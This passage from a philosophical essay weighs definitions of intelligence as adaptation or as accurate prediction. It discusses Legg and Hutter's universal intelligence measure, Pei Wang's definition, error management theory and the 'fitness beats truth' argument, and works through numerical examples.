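One reply to the counterexamples is that intelligence comes in degrees, so viruses and tardigrades have very little of it and people have a lot. This reply works only if the scale ranks creatures sensibly. If the scale measures fitness, the non-solvers rank above the solvers, and a thriving bacterium may rank above a human being. If it measures individual adaptation of any kind, someone who tans easily is slightly more intelligent, other things being equal, than someone who burns. A scale that avoids these results has to measure something else, such as how much a creature can learn.

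In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Intelligence is a very difficult concept and many people have different definitions*, Julia Harris of the Francis Crick Institute suggests a separate scale for each species, based on how well individuals perform the behaviours that their niche requires. We could use such a scale to compare two crows, but Harris leaves open how to convert one species' scale into another's. Another contributor thinks that all animals are intelligent because each has evolved to do particular things in its own niche. On that view, we can't call a crow more intelligent than a worm.

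A more promising reply is that only adaptation by cognitive means counts as intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai rely on this idea when they object that tanning doesn't show cognitive ability, and their definition of human intelligence requires perceptual and cognitive processes such as attention, vision and hearing. But the reply is circular unless "cognitive" can be defined without mentioning intelligence.

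It is hard to define "cognitive" so that it covers the right cases. It can't just mean "controlled by the brain", because the brain also controls shivering. If it means "using information", it may include tanning, since skin cells detect damage from ultraviolet light and signal to the cells that make pigment. Chen considers counting only adaptations that rest on an individual's beliefs and desires. This excludes tanning, but Chen thinks it makes the definition less exact and harder to test. To apply it to a migrating bird, we would need to know whether the bird believes it is going somewhere warm.

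Researchers in basal cognition, the study of cognition in cells and in organisms without brains, accept the broad scope. In *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, Dodig-Crnkovic (2026) says an organism has cognition if it takes in information, stores or changes it, and uses it to control its behaviour and its interactions with its surroundings. She defines intelligence as the ability to learn, solve problems and adapt behaviour to experience or to changes in the surroundings. She places living things on a spectrum, from bacteria, whose colonies adapt as groups, through plants, which adjust their structure to what they detect, to great apes and humans, who have language and can think about their own thinking.

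Her evidence includes a 2024 study in which Kukushkin and colleagues found memory-like effects in cells other than neurons, with molecular machinery that neurons also use. Immune cells adjust their responses to past encounters, and fungi adjust their growth to past and present food supplies. Some materials, such as metal alloys that return to an earlier shape, also store information about their past, but she doesn't call them cognitive because they don't maintain themselves as living things do.

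Other biologists extend the idea to the growth of the body. *Darwin's agential materials* takes William James's idea that intelligence is the ability to reach the same goal by different means and applies it to cells and tissues. According to *Collective intelligence*, evolution has used many of the same mechanisms, including electrical networks, to coordinate both neurons and the cells that build a body. In Carnap's terms, this is an argument from fruitfulness, since a broad concept is worth some odd results if it leads to discoveries such as shared mechanisms.

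Dodig-Crnkovic's defence of calling cells intelligent is respectable, but it doesn't support equating intelligence with fitness. The evidence is that cells remember, learn and behave flexibly, not that they survive or multiply. A cell that remembers a chemical may die a minute later, and a grass can cover a continent without remembering anything. If Dodig-Crnkovic is right, intelligence is much more common than people think, but it is still different from fitness.

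Her example of bacteria that adapt to antibiotics, which she counts as collective intelligence, is harder to classify. The individual cells may be changing their behaviour in response to the drug and to signals from their neighbours, which fits her definition. But a colony can also adapt by natural selection. Suppose ten bacteria in a million happen to be resistant, and the drug kills all the others. The ten multiply, and soon the whole colony is resistant, though no bacterium has learned anything.

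### Would natural selection itself be intelligent?

If intelligence is adaptation, meaning the process that produces useful traits, then natural selection is intelligent by definition. Anyone who judges intelligence by results has a reason to accept this conclusion, because the products of natural selection, such as eyes and wings, are more impressive than most things people have designed.

There are better arguments for calling natural selection intelligent than its results. Frank describes natural selection as "inherently an inductive process by which information accumulates in populations". As some types become more common and others rarer, a population's make-up comes to reflect what has worked in its environment, even though nobody specifies which traits are fit. A similar process may occur inside brains. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes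 the theory of neural group selection, in which variation and selection operate first among the connections between neurons and then among groups of neurons. Genetic evolution is too slow to prepare an animal for every situation it will meet, so the animal needs a faster process within its own lifetime. If selection among neurons is part of intelligence, one could argue that selection among organisms is a slow form of intelligence.

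The likeness between natural selection and thinking is incomplete, because a thinking animal usually wants something. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out that natural selection optimises no reward signal and minimises no loss function, the measure of error that engineers train a machine-learning system to reduce. Natural selection therefore fails James's test, since it has no goal to reach by different means. When biologists talk about purpose, they apply the idea to organisms. According to *The purpose of adaptation*, selection makes organisms look as if their purpose were to maximise their fitness.

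Natural selection also doesn't seem to learn how to adapt. *Natural Induction*, a 2024 article about how physical networks can adapt without selection, notes that the process Darwin described includes no ability to adapt better with experience. A person who has solved ten puzzles is usually better at the eleventh. Past selection can leave a species better able to evolve, for example by changing how its embryos develop, but the article suggests that the developing network may be responsible for this.

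*How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* distinguishes intelligence from speed, sharp teeth and camouflage, because intelligence lets an animal choose how and when to use them. It defines intelligence as the ability to find effective solutions to problems that random trial and error would probably not solve. Natural selection might pass this test, because mutations are random but selection keeps the ones that help. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, so random guessing is impractical. If each dial clicks when it is set correctly, a thief needs to try at most 100 settings. Natural selection can solve problems of this kind, where each partial solution is useful on its own. A human planner can also accept a loss now for a gain later, which selection alone cannot do.

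A defender of the adaptation definition could accept that natural selection is intelligent, but would then give up much of what makes Darwin's theory interesting, which is that it explains how minds could come from a process that has no mind. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that complex design can arise from the bottom up, with no intelligence directing it. If natural selection counts as intelligent, biologists can still explain how brains evolved, but they can no longer say that intelligence arose from something without it.

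## Can adaptation be qualified so that only intelligent adaptation counts?

Someone who thinks that intelligence is a kind of adaptation, but would not call a tan or natural selection intelligent, has to say which kind. "Adaptation by cognitive means" is not enough without a definition of "cognitive". AI researchers have suggested two qualifications that avoid that word. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter require a system to do well in many different environments. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, requires a system to adapt with insufficient knowledge and time.

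### Success in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for what ten earlier definitions, including Colvin's and Pintner's, have in common. They concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals "in a wide range of environments". The definition does not mention adaptation, but they think success across many environments requires it, because an agent that can't know in advance what it will face has to learn quickly. The definition also does not list abilities such as reasoning or memory. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and allow that other creatures might produce the same effect with abilities humans lack.

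To make the definition exact, they imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so the environment sets the task by what it rewards, much as a trainer uses food to teach a dog a trick. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps them. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the player should always guess one. If each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, guessing one wins only 32 percent of the time and guessing two wins 64 percent, so a good player notices the bias and switches to two.

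Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its intelligence. The sum Σ covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including environments that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more than complex ones.

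No environment may give more than 1 in total reward. This keeps the sum finite and settles how to compare quick gains with later ones. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another earns 0.2 a round for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1 every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Rewards that add up to at most 1 must shrink over time, and how fast they shrink determines how much later gains count in each environment.

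Suppose there are only two environments, with unrealistically short programs. A lever game, which rewards an agent for alternating between up and down, takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8. A card game takes 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32. A card specialist expects a reward of 0.2 in the lever game and 1 in the card game, while a generalist expects 0.8 and 0.3.

Specialist: 0.2 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.056

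Generalist: 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.3 × 1/32 ≈ 0.109

The generalist scores almost twice as high as the specialist, but it would lose by 1.1 to 1.2 if both games counted equally. For similar reasons, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to score very low, since it could play only chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it would gain at least a little reward in most environments.

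Agents that plan ahead also score higher under the formula. In a playground game that Legg and Hutter describe, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and earn a larger one on the way down. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two rounds, but an agent that considers only the next reward never climbs. Chen's complaint that the adaptation definition overemphasises reactions to the present therefore has little force against this version.

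### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Testers mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule, and the weights likewise favour agents that expect simple rules.

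*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is questionable, because the length of the program that describes a world has no obvious connection to how likely anyone is to live there.

However, Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally. There are infinitely many, and according to Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, roughly, no method beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Some critics have concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure because its weights are unequal. This is a good answer, but it means their measure can rank agents only by favouring some environments over others, so the choice of weights matters a great deal.

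### What the formula can't settle

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity can only be approximated. Legg and Hutter compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. They suggest estimating an agent's score by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting each result by the length of the program that generates the environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also says that the measure is not suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

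The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Switching machines changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, but a few bits can be enough to change which agent scores higher. If the lever game took 6 bits on another machine and the card game 3, the specialist would score 0.128 and the generalist 0.05, reversing their order.

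Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid the cultural bias of ordinary tests, in which someone has to decide how much puzzles and vocabulary should count. Their formula avoids favouring human skills, but someone still has to choose the machine. They admit that changing the machine can change how agents rank, though they expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

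An agent that never learns could also do well on Legg and Hutter's measure. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine could get a high score, and they don't mind, because it would still be able to solve a huge range of problems.

How damaging this is depends on the table. Take two games that look identical at the start. One rewards "up" and the other rewards "down", and in both the right choice earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. An agent that always chooses "up" earns 1 in the first game and nothing in the second. An agent that starts with "up" and switches if it earns nothing gets 1 in the first game and 1/2 in the second. To match this agent, the table must contain a reply to every possible history of play, such as "down" after "up"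 has failed. Its entries never change, but it behaves exactly like a learner. If each round allows two actions and four signals, there are 8²⁰ possible histories after twenty rounds, which is more than a billion billion, so nobody could build a table that covered them all. A high score is therefore good evidence of learning in practice, but the definition doesn't require learning.

Legg and Hutter also leave out efficiency. They say a rat that learned and solved problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter proposed, gets the highest possible score on their measure. It considers every possible environment and every possible future before it acts. Wang objects in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that people don't usually think it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best. As far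 as he knows, every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or not.

### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Wang's 2019 article defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings when it has to work with "insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has insufficient knowledge if it doesn't know a procedure that would solve its problem perfectly, and insufficient resources if it lacks the time or memory to carry the procedure out.

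He divides the shortage into three conditions. The system must be finite, with limited processing and memory. It must work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer loses value. It must also be open, so it has to deal with any task or information it receives, even if this goes beyond its skills or contradicts its beliefs. A night nurse works under all three conditions, because she can do only so much at once, patients call while she is busy with others, and some have symptoms she has never seen.

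Wang says "insufficient" rather than "limited" because limited resources may still be enough. Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality influenced him. It holds that people decide with limited information and computing power, but Wang thinks a system could fit that description while accepting only tasks it can already do. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but it has enough for every sum it accepts, so it doesn't meet Wang's conditions.

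Wang also narrows "adaptation" to individual adaptation that depends on the system's own experience, which excludes evolution. He adds that adaptation "refers to the attempt, not the consequence". Suppose a shopkeeper sells out of umbrellas every week for ten wet weeks, so she orders more, and then a drought begins. She loses money, but on Wang's definition she has adapted, because her past sales supported the order.

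This definition can help explain success without circularity because adapting doesn't guarantee success. Wang thinks nothing could guarantee success. He cites David Hume, who argued that no reasoning from the past can show that the future will resemble it, or even that it probably will.

Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from luck. They imagine a game in which a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note, so an intelligent player will soon say "yes" every time. But the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent takes the actions we would expect to be most likely to succeed. Their formula still measures average success across many environments,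 whereas Wang's definition does not require success even on average.

If success isn't the standard, however, Wang needs another way to tell good attempts from bad ones, since a gambler who bets on red after every run of blacks is also adjusting to experience. He proposes that a system should do the best its knowledge and resources allow, which he calls relative rationality. This standard requires an account of what past experience supports. Wang offers one in his reasoning system, NARS, which rates each belief by the evidence the system has collected for it and revises the rating as more evidence arrives.

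### Intelligence and instinct

According to Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however impressive. We usually call such an ability instinct in animals and computation in computers. A chess program that always plays brilliantly but never changes is instinctive in this sense.

*Intelligence as adaptation*, part of Wang's online book on intelligence, uses a graph of problem-solving ability over time to explain the contrast. The line is flat for an instinctive system and rises for one that learns, and Wang suggests that the slope indicates intelligence. Suppose one machine solves 80 problems out of 100 every month, while another solves 20 in its first month and 10 more each month after that. The learning machine overtakes the fixed one only in the eighth month, but on Wang's view it is more intelligent from the start.

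An intelligent system is better than an instinctive one only when the environment changes, but slowly enough for past experience to remain a useful guide. If the environment never changes, or changes predictably, an instinctive system is usually simpler and more efficient. If the environment is completely unpredictable, neither kind of system can cope.

The slope also helps explain why intelligence tests suit people better than machines. Psychologists originally calculated IQ by dividing mental age by actual age, so a ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 had learned as much as an average twelve-year-old. Wang argues that this works because babies start with very similar abilities, so a child who can do more has probably learned faster. A programmer can give a machine any ability at the start, so its score doesn't show whether it has learned anything.

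Chen raises two objections to defining intelligence as efficient learning, and they also apply to the slope. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so the definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Learning also rarely happens at a constant rate. One student may learn the first 90 percent of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes fast, and it is unclear which is more intelligent.

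Wang could give up a single score and keep his definition. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) points out that we can sometimes compare things even when we can't measure them because they have no natural unit or because some pairs can't be ranked. On this view, we could say that a crow is more intelligent than a worm without ranking the two students.

### How many researchers accept Wang's definition?

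*Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Monett and Lewis, 2018) presents preliminary results from a survey of professionals in various sectors. According to Chen, the respondents included AI researchers and engineers, and 56 percent agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, the most support for any of the nine definitions offered.

This survey result is evidence that the definition fits how many specialists use the word, which is part of what Carnap meant by similarity. It is weaker evidence that they prefer the scarcity condition, since someone could agree mainly because the definition mentions adaptation. Someone could also agree with Wang's definition without rejecting every other one. The survey did not end the disagreement. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers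 from several fields because it was still unclear what researchers meant by "intelligence".

### Resilient Experts and Fragile Geniuses

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's article, some of which concerned its use for defining AI. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, wanted a wider definition. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had defined only intelligence and had given only a theory of what it is. Wang calls his proposal a working definition and judges it by Carnap's criteria, so it may depart from ordinary use if the benefits justify doing so.

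Crosby and Shevlin describe two kinds of system that they think he wrongly excludes. Resilient Experts have enough knowledge and backup methods to avoid shortages. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks and the position of the sun, calculate the polarisation of light on overcast days, and track their own speed and direction, so they rarely if ever lack what they need to find their way. Crosby and Shevlin contrast such experts with "Resilient Idiots", such as nematode worms and shellfish, which avoid uncertainty because their goals are simple and their surroundings stable.

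Wang's article partly answers this by applying the shortage to a system's overall situation, not to every task. A bee that always finds its way home may still have to learn which flowers are in bloom. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this answer and ask us to imagine an expert with plenty of knowledge and resources in every area. It matters how the expert got them. A doctor who has learned to treat every known disease still has the capacity to adapt, and would use it if a new disease appeared. A machine built with all the treatments but unable to learn more would lack that capacity. Wang can count the doctor as intelligent, but he must class the machine with the chess program.

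A Fragile Genius is brilliant at something complex but copes badly with uncertainty. Crosby and Shevlin imagine a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. They think most of us are Fragile Geniuses, since few people could find food or build a shelter without their culture and its technology.

The composer example is less of a problem for Wang than Crosby and Shevlin suggest. No known procedure reliably produces a great symphony, so a composer has to work with insufficient knowledge and adjust as he goes. The example is a bigger problem for Legg and Hutter, whose formula would give the composer little credit for success in one complex field, as it does with Deep Blue. Crosby and Shevlin propose giving more credit for complex tasks, but that would conflict with the formula's weights, which make complex environments count for less.

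### Adaptation under chosen constraints

Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, called Wang's definition the most important so far because he thinks it identifies what is unique to intelligence. New situations keep arising, so intelligent systems can't rely only on ready-made ways of acting and have to work out new ones. But he found "adaptation" too loose a word, since even sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket.

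Thórisson proposed "discretionarily constrained adaptation", in which the agent or someone else can freely add constraints on how the agent adapts. For example, we can ask a person to do the dishes without breaking them, or to finish before noon, and she can also set such limits herself. He argues that this distinguishes thought from evolution, which can't take on arbitrary goals. But a pigeon breeder imposes arbitrary goals on selection by choosing which birds to mate. Wang's requirement that adaptation take place within one system's lifetime excludes selective breeding more clearly than Thórisson's amendment does.

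### Which counterexamples remain?

The table applies Legg and Hutter's formula and Wang's definition to some of the difficult cases.

| Case | Legg and Hutter's formula | Wang's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A tardigrade that survives freezing | Negligible score | Not intelligent |
| Skin that tans in the sun | Negligible score | Not intelligent |
| A bird that migrates by an inherited compass | Low score | Not intelligent in this respect |
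| An immune system that learns to fight a new virus | Very low score | Arguably intelligent |
| A vast table of good replies | High score | Not intelligent |
| The composer who can't feed himself | Low score | Intelligent |

Chen objects that tardigrades and some viruses also succeed in diverse environments. This is a fair objection to Legg and Hutter's phrase, but not to their formula, under which an agent scores only by choosing actions in response to signals. A tardigrade's tough body would not help it in the lever game. Chen's jumping spider would probably earn a small score, which seems about right.

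Wang excludes the tardigrade and the tan because neither involves a change in how the system solves problems. Skin responds to the sun in the same basic way throughout a person's life. An immune system is much harder to exclude. It has a limited number of cells, it must act before an infection spreads, and it faces viruses it has never encountered. It also remembers them, so it usually responds better the next time. Wang could reply that the immune system isn't really open, because it has only one kind of task. But he would then have to say how many kinds of task a system needs, which brings back the question of breadth.

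Thórisson's amendment seems to exclude the immune system, since we can't ask it to clear an infection before noon. But we can't give a six-month-old baby such constraints either, and she learns very quickly. She would qualify if she set her own constraints, for example by crawling round a rug because she dislikes the feel of it. To confirm this, we would have to know why she took that route, and Chen found the same difficulty with requiring beliefs and desires.

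## Do accurate prediction and adaptation always go together?

Wang tried to narrow adaptation without mentioning prediction, as did Legg and Hutter. Poth and colleagues combine the two, describing intelligent behaviour as adaptive control that an organism achieves by predicting accurately. If better prediction always meant better adaptation, it would hardly matter whether we defined intelligence as adaptation or as accurate prediction, but false alarms seem to show that it doesn't.

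### Running from nothing

Suppose a predator causes 5 percent of the rustles a deer hears. The deer loses 1 unit of energy if it runs from nothing and 100 if it fails to run from a predator. For simplicity, assume it loses nothing by running from a real predator. A deer that always runs loses an average of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units per rustle, and one that never runs loses 0.05 × 100 = 5. The deer that always runs is much better adapted, but it acts as if every rustle were a predator, which is wrong 95 percent of the time.

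The deer may still be predicting accurately. It may correctly put the chance of a predator at 5 percent and run anyway, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. With these costs, running is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1 in 101.

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with false alarms from burnt toast so that they will be warned of a real fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses it to explain why panic attacks and coughs so often occur without any danger. In his example, fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so an animal should flee from any noise with more than a 1 percent chance of being a lion. At that threshold, 99 percent of flights are false alarms. Nesse applies this figure to all the animal's flights, but the overall share is lower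 because the animal also flees from louder noises that are more likely to be lions.

Better prediction would still help the deer. Suppose predators always rustle close to the ground, but only a fifth of the wind's rustles are that low. A deer that runs only from low rustles loses an average of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 per rustle instead of 0.95. About four in five of its flights are still false alarms.

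The two definitions can still rank animals differently. For example, one deer might put the chance of a predator at 5 percent whenever it hears a rustle, while a fearful deer is always certain there is a predator and a carefree deer is always certain there isn't. On Gamez's accuracy score, where 1 is perfect, they get 1, 0.12 and 0.84 respectively. The carefree deer predicts much better than the fearful one but is much worse adapted.

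The accurate deer does as well as the fearful one, and it can also adjust if the losses change. If food became scarce and a needless run meant a loss of 10, the average loss per rustle would be 9.5 for always running and still 5 for never running. The accurate deer would stop running, but the fearful one would keep wasting energy.

### Are human biases adaptive errors?

Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory in 2000. They argued that if one kind of mistake was regularly more costly than another during our evolution, natural selection should have biased our judgement towards the cheaper mistake. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, illustrate this with a person who glimpses something that could be a snake or a stick. If we measure each mistake by how much worse it is than the right response, the person should treat the thing as a snake when

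p(glimpse | snake) / p(glimpse | stick) > [p(stick) / p(snake)] × [cost of false alarm / cost of miss]

The left side is the probability that a snake would produce that glimpse, divided by the probability that a stick would. If there are nine sticks for every snake and a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the right side is 9 × 1/50 = 0.18. The person should then jump back even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce the glimpse, although the chance that it is a snake is only about 2 percent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 9, and the person should jump back only if a snake is more than nine times as likely as a stick to produce the glimpse.

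Haselton and Nettle apply the theory to many human biases. For example, people judge that a sound growing louder is approaching faster than a matching fading sound is moving away, which may prepare them early for a collision. Men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest, and Haselton and Nettle suggest this bias helped ancestral men miss fewer chances to reproduce.

These look like useful false beliefs, but Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that standard, engineers who design a nuclear plant to survive an enormous earthquake believe that one is coming, even if they think it very unlikely. Johnson et al. (2013) mention this design problem as one where error management could help.

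In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object that error management theory confuses biased behaviour with biased belief. They imagine that 2 percent of women would welcome an approach from George Clooney, that he knows this exactly, and that he minds a missed opportunity far more than a slap. He approaches every woman he meets and is slapped 98 percent of the time, but he holds no false belief. In this example, the theory adds little to the ordinary advice to weigh each outcome by its probability and value.

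McKay and Efferson think the theory becomes more interesting if something prevents people from having accurate beliefs, perhaps because the brain circuits for them would use too much energy. Someone who hears an approaching object would do best to estimate its arrival time correctly and then decide to move early. If she can't, she is better off expecting it too soon than too late.

Misperception could help an animal survive if its response is fixed. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survives more often as a result. If the animal always runs when a predator seems to be 20 feet away, and 20 feet is too late, the error makes it run in time. Natural selection could instead have made the animal start running when the predator was farther away, and left its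 eyesight accurate. But if eyesight was easier to change, the better adapted animal is the one that sees less accurately, though it may misjudge its jumps across streams.

It is difficult to show that people's beliefs are biased, and not just their behaviour. In 2009 Wilke and Barrett asked people to predict whether they would find fruit or nothing at each step of a computer game. Both mistakes counted equally, so the players had no reason to favour one. They seemed to expect finds to come in runs, and not to learn that the order was random. McKay and Efferson call this suggestive but inconclusive, because every way of guessing does equally well in a random sequence. The players might have known this and guessed in runs anyway. In a better experiment, people with accurate beliefs would act differently from people with biased ones.

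### When the false belief itself helps

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for beliefs that help people because they are false. They excluded cautious policies such as the deer's, which need no false belief, and errors that are only side effects of something useful. A car's wing mirror, for example, makes other cars look farther away than they are, but drivers benefit from the wide view, not from the distortion. A closer parallel to a helpful false belief is an imaginary alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead each night without its owner's knowledge, which gets the owner up in time until they find out. Of the human candidates they considered, they accepted only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities or prospects.

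Suppose a runner thinks she has a 40 percent chance of finishing a marathon, so she trains half-heartedly and her chance is in fact 40 percent. If she thought it was 80 percent, she would train harder and have a 60 percent chance. The false belief would help her more than the true one. But if she could train hard whatever she believed, she could correctly expect a 60 percent chance and wouldn't need the false belief. It helps only people whose effort depends on their confidence, though there are probably many of them.

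For such people, the two definitions conflict. The runner's exaggerated confidence helps her finish, so it makes her more intelligent if intelligence is adaptation, but less intelligent if intelligence is accurate prediction.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks, raises a similar problem. It can lead to bad decisions, but it may have helped our ancestors, perhaps by making them stubborn advocates for their own side. Today, a member of a strict religious sect who dismisses every failed prophecy may keep the home and friends she would lose if she noticed the failures. On the adaptation definition, ignoring the evidence is the more intelligent response within the sect. This seems wrong, and the prediction definition avoids it.

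### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that natural selection generally eliminates accurate perception. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) compares two strategies for choosing between things an organism senses. An organism using the "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation and compares the benefits of those states. An organism using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the benefit over every state that could have caused each sensation, weighted by each state's probability.

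In their example an organism can eat three foods but has only two sensations, which we can call red and green.

| Food | Share of all food | Benefit | Chance of looking red | Chance of looking green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Red food is most probably B, and green food is most probably C. B is better than C, so the Truth organism chooses red, which has an average benefit of 5. But green food has a one in five chance of being A, which is very nourishing, so its average benefit is (20 + 4 + 3 × 3) / 5 = 6.6. The Fitness-only organism therefore chooses green.

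Prakash and colleagues then consider all possible ways of assigning benefits and probabilities to states of the world. Their theorem is that the Fitness-only strategy drives the Truth strategy to extinction in at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) of these cases, where n is the number of sensations. That is at least a third of cases for four sensations and at least 98 percent for 101. They conclude that our senses are like a computer's desktop, whose icons help us use the machine without showing what goes on inside it.

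The theorem doesn't show that accurate prediction loses. The Truth organism treats green food as C, although there is a 40 percent chance that it is something else. The Fitness-only organism is the better predictor, because it considers every possibility and needs the right probabilities for each. Prakash and colleagues defend their version of Truth by noting that vision scientists often model perception as choosing the most probable scene. That is a fair reason to criticise those models, but someone who defines intelligence as accurate prediction can count the uncertainty as part of the prediction.

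The theorem also counts every possible pattern of benefits, including ones where a tiny change in the amount of a resource changes the benefit sharply. In nature, a small change in the amount of water usually changes the benefit only slightly, so an animal that knows the most probable amount has a good idea of the benefit. But Prakash and colleagues are right that more is not always better, since an animal can die of thirst or drown.

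A more important limitation is that the organism has only one task. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. If the frog only laid eggs, it would not need to tell very salty pools from very fresh ones, since both are bad for its eggs. But if the best fly larvae live in fresh water, it needs to tell them apart when it is hungry. Berke and colleagues simulated agents that chose resources and whose perceptual systems stayed the same when their goals changed. Successful agents passed on their systems, with occasional mutations. The more independent goals the agents had, the more accurately the fittest systems represented the world.

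Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves that if an animal has to use one perceptual system for many tasks, selection favours a system that separates any two states of the world that call for different answers in at least one task. The system can merge other states without loss, so it needs to be accurate only about what matters to the animal. The theorem of Prakash and colleagues is the special case of a single task. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, argue that accuracy about things that seem useless may also help if the environment changes, though only up to a point.

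### Weighting predictions by their usefulness

Where the two definitions disagree, someone who wants to keep one should keep lower prediction error and treat adaptation as a usual result of intelligence. When a false belief helps, it does so because of a particular limitation, such as an inflexible rule for running away or a community that punishes doubt. Without that limitation, the accurate predictor does at least as well. The adaptation definition would also reverse the intelligence ranking of the fearful and carefree deer when food grew scarce, as it did for the solvers and non-solvers when they moved.

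The prediction definition also has an awkward result, because it makes the carefree deer more intelligent than the fearful one. Giving more weight to predictions that matter more, to avoid this, can reward a deer for exaggerating the danger. Suppose we weight each rustle by the harm a wrong prediction could do, so that a predator counts 100 times as much as the wind. In 100 rustles, the five predators count for 500 points and the 95 gusts of wind for 95. If each deer earns points in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened, the fearful deer earns 84 percent of the points, the carefree deer 16 percent, and the accurate deer only 19 percent.

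It is better to weight the questions and judge the answers only by their accuracy. Dalla Riva's model does this by taking a weighted average of the squared errors, where each task's weight can reflect how often it arises and how much it affects fitness. For a hawk, for example, detecting movement would count for much more than distinguishing the textures of still objects. Suppose one deer has an accuracy of 0.9 about predators and 0.3 about the weather, and another has the reverse. Their simple averages are equal, but if predators get 80 percent of the weight, the first deer scores 0.78 and the second 0.42.

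With these weights, the accurate deer again scores highest on predicting predators. The carefree deer still scores higher than the fearful one, but that is easier to accept once we separate how well an animal predicts from how well it fares.

Someone still has to choose how much weight each prediction gets. If the weights depend on survival and reproduction, an astronomer who predicts eclipses to the second gets almost no credit for it. If they depend on what each person cares about, the astronomer scores well, but so does someone who cares only about television and has memorised the schedule.

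## Why would a system that minimises prediction error act at all?

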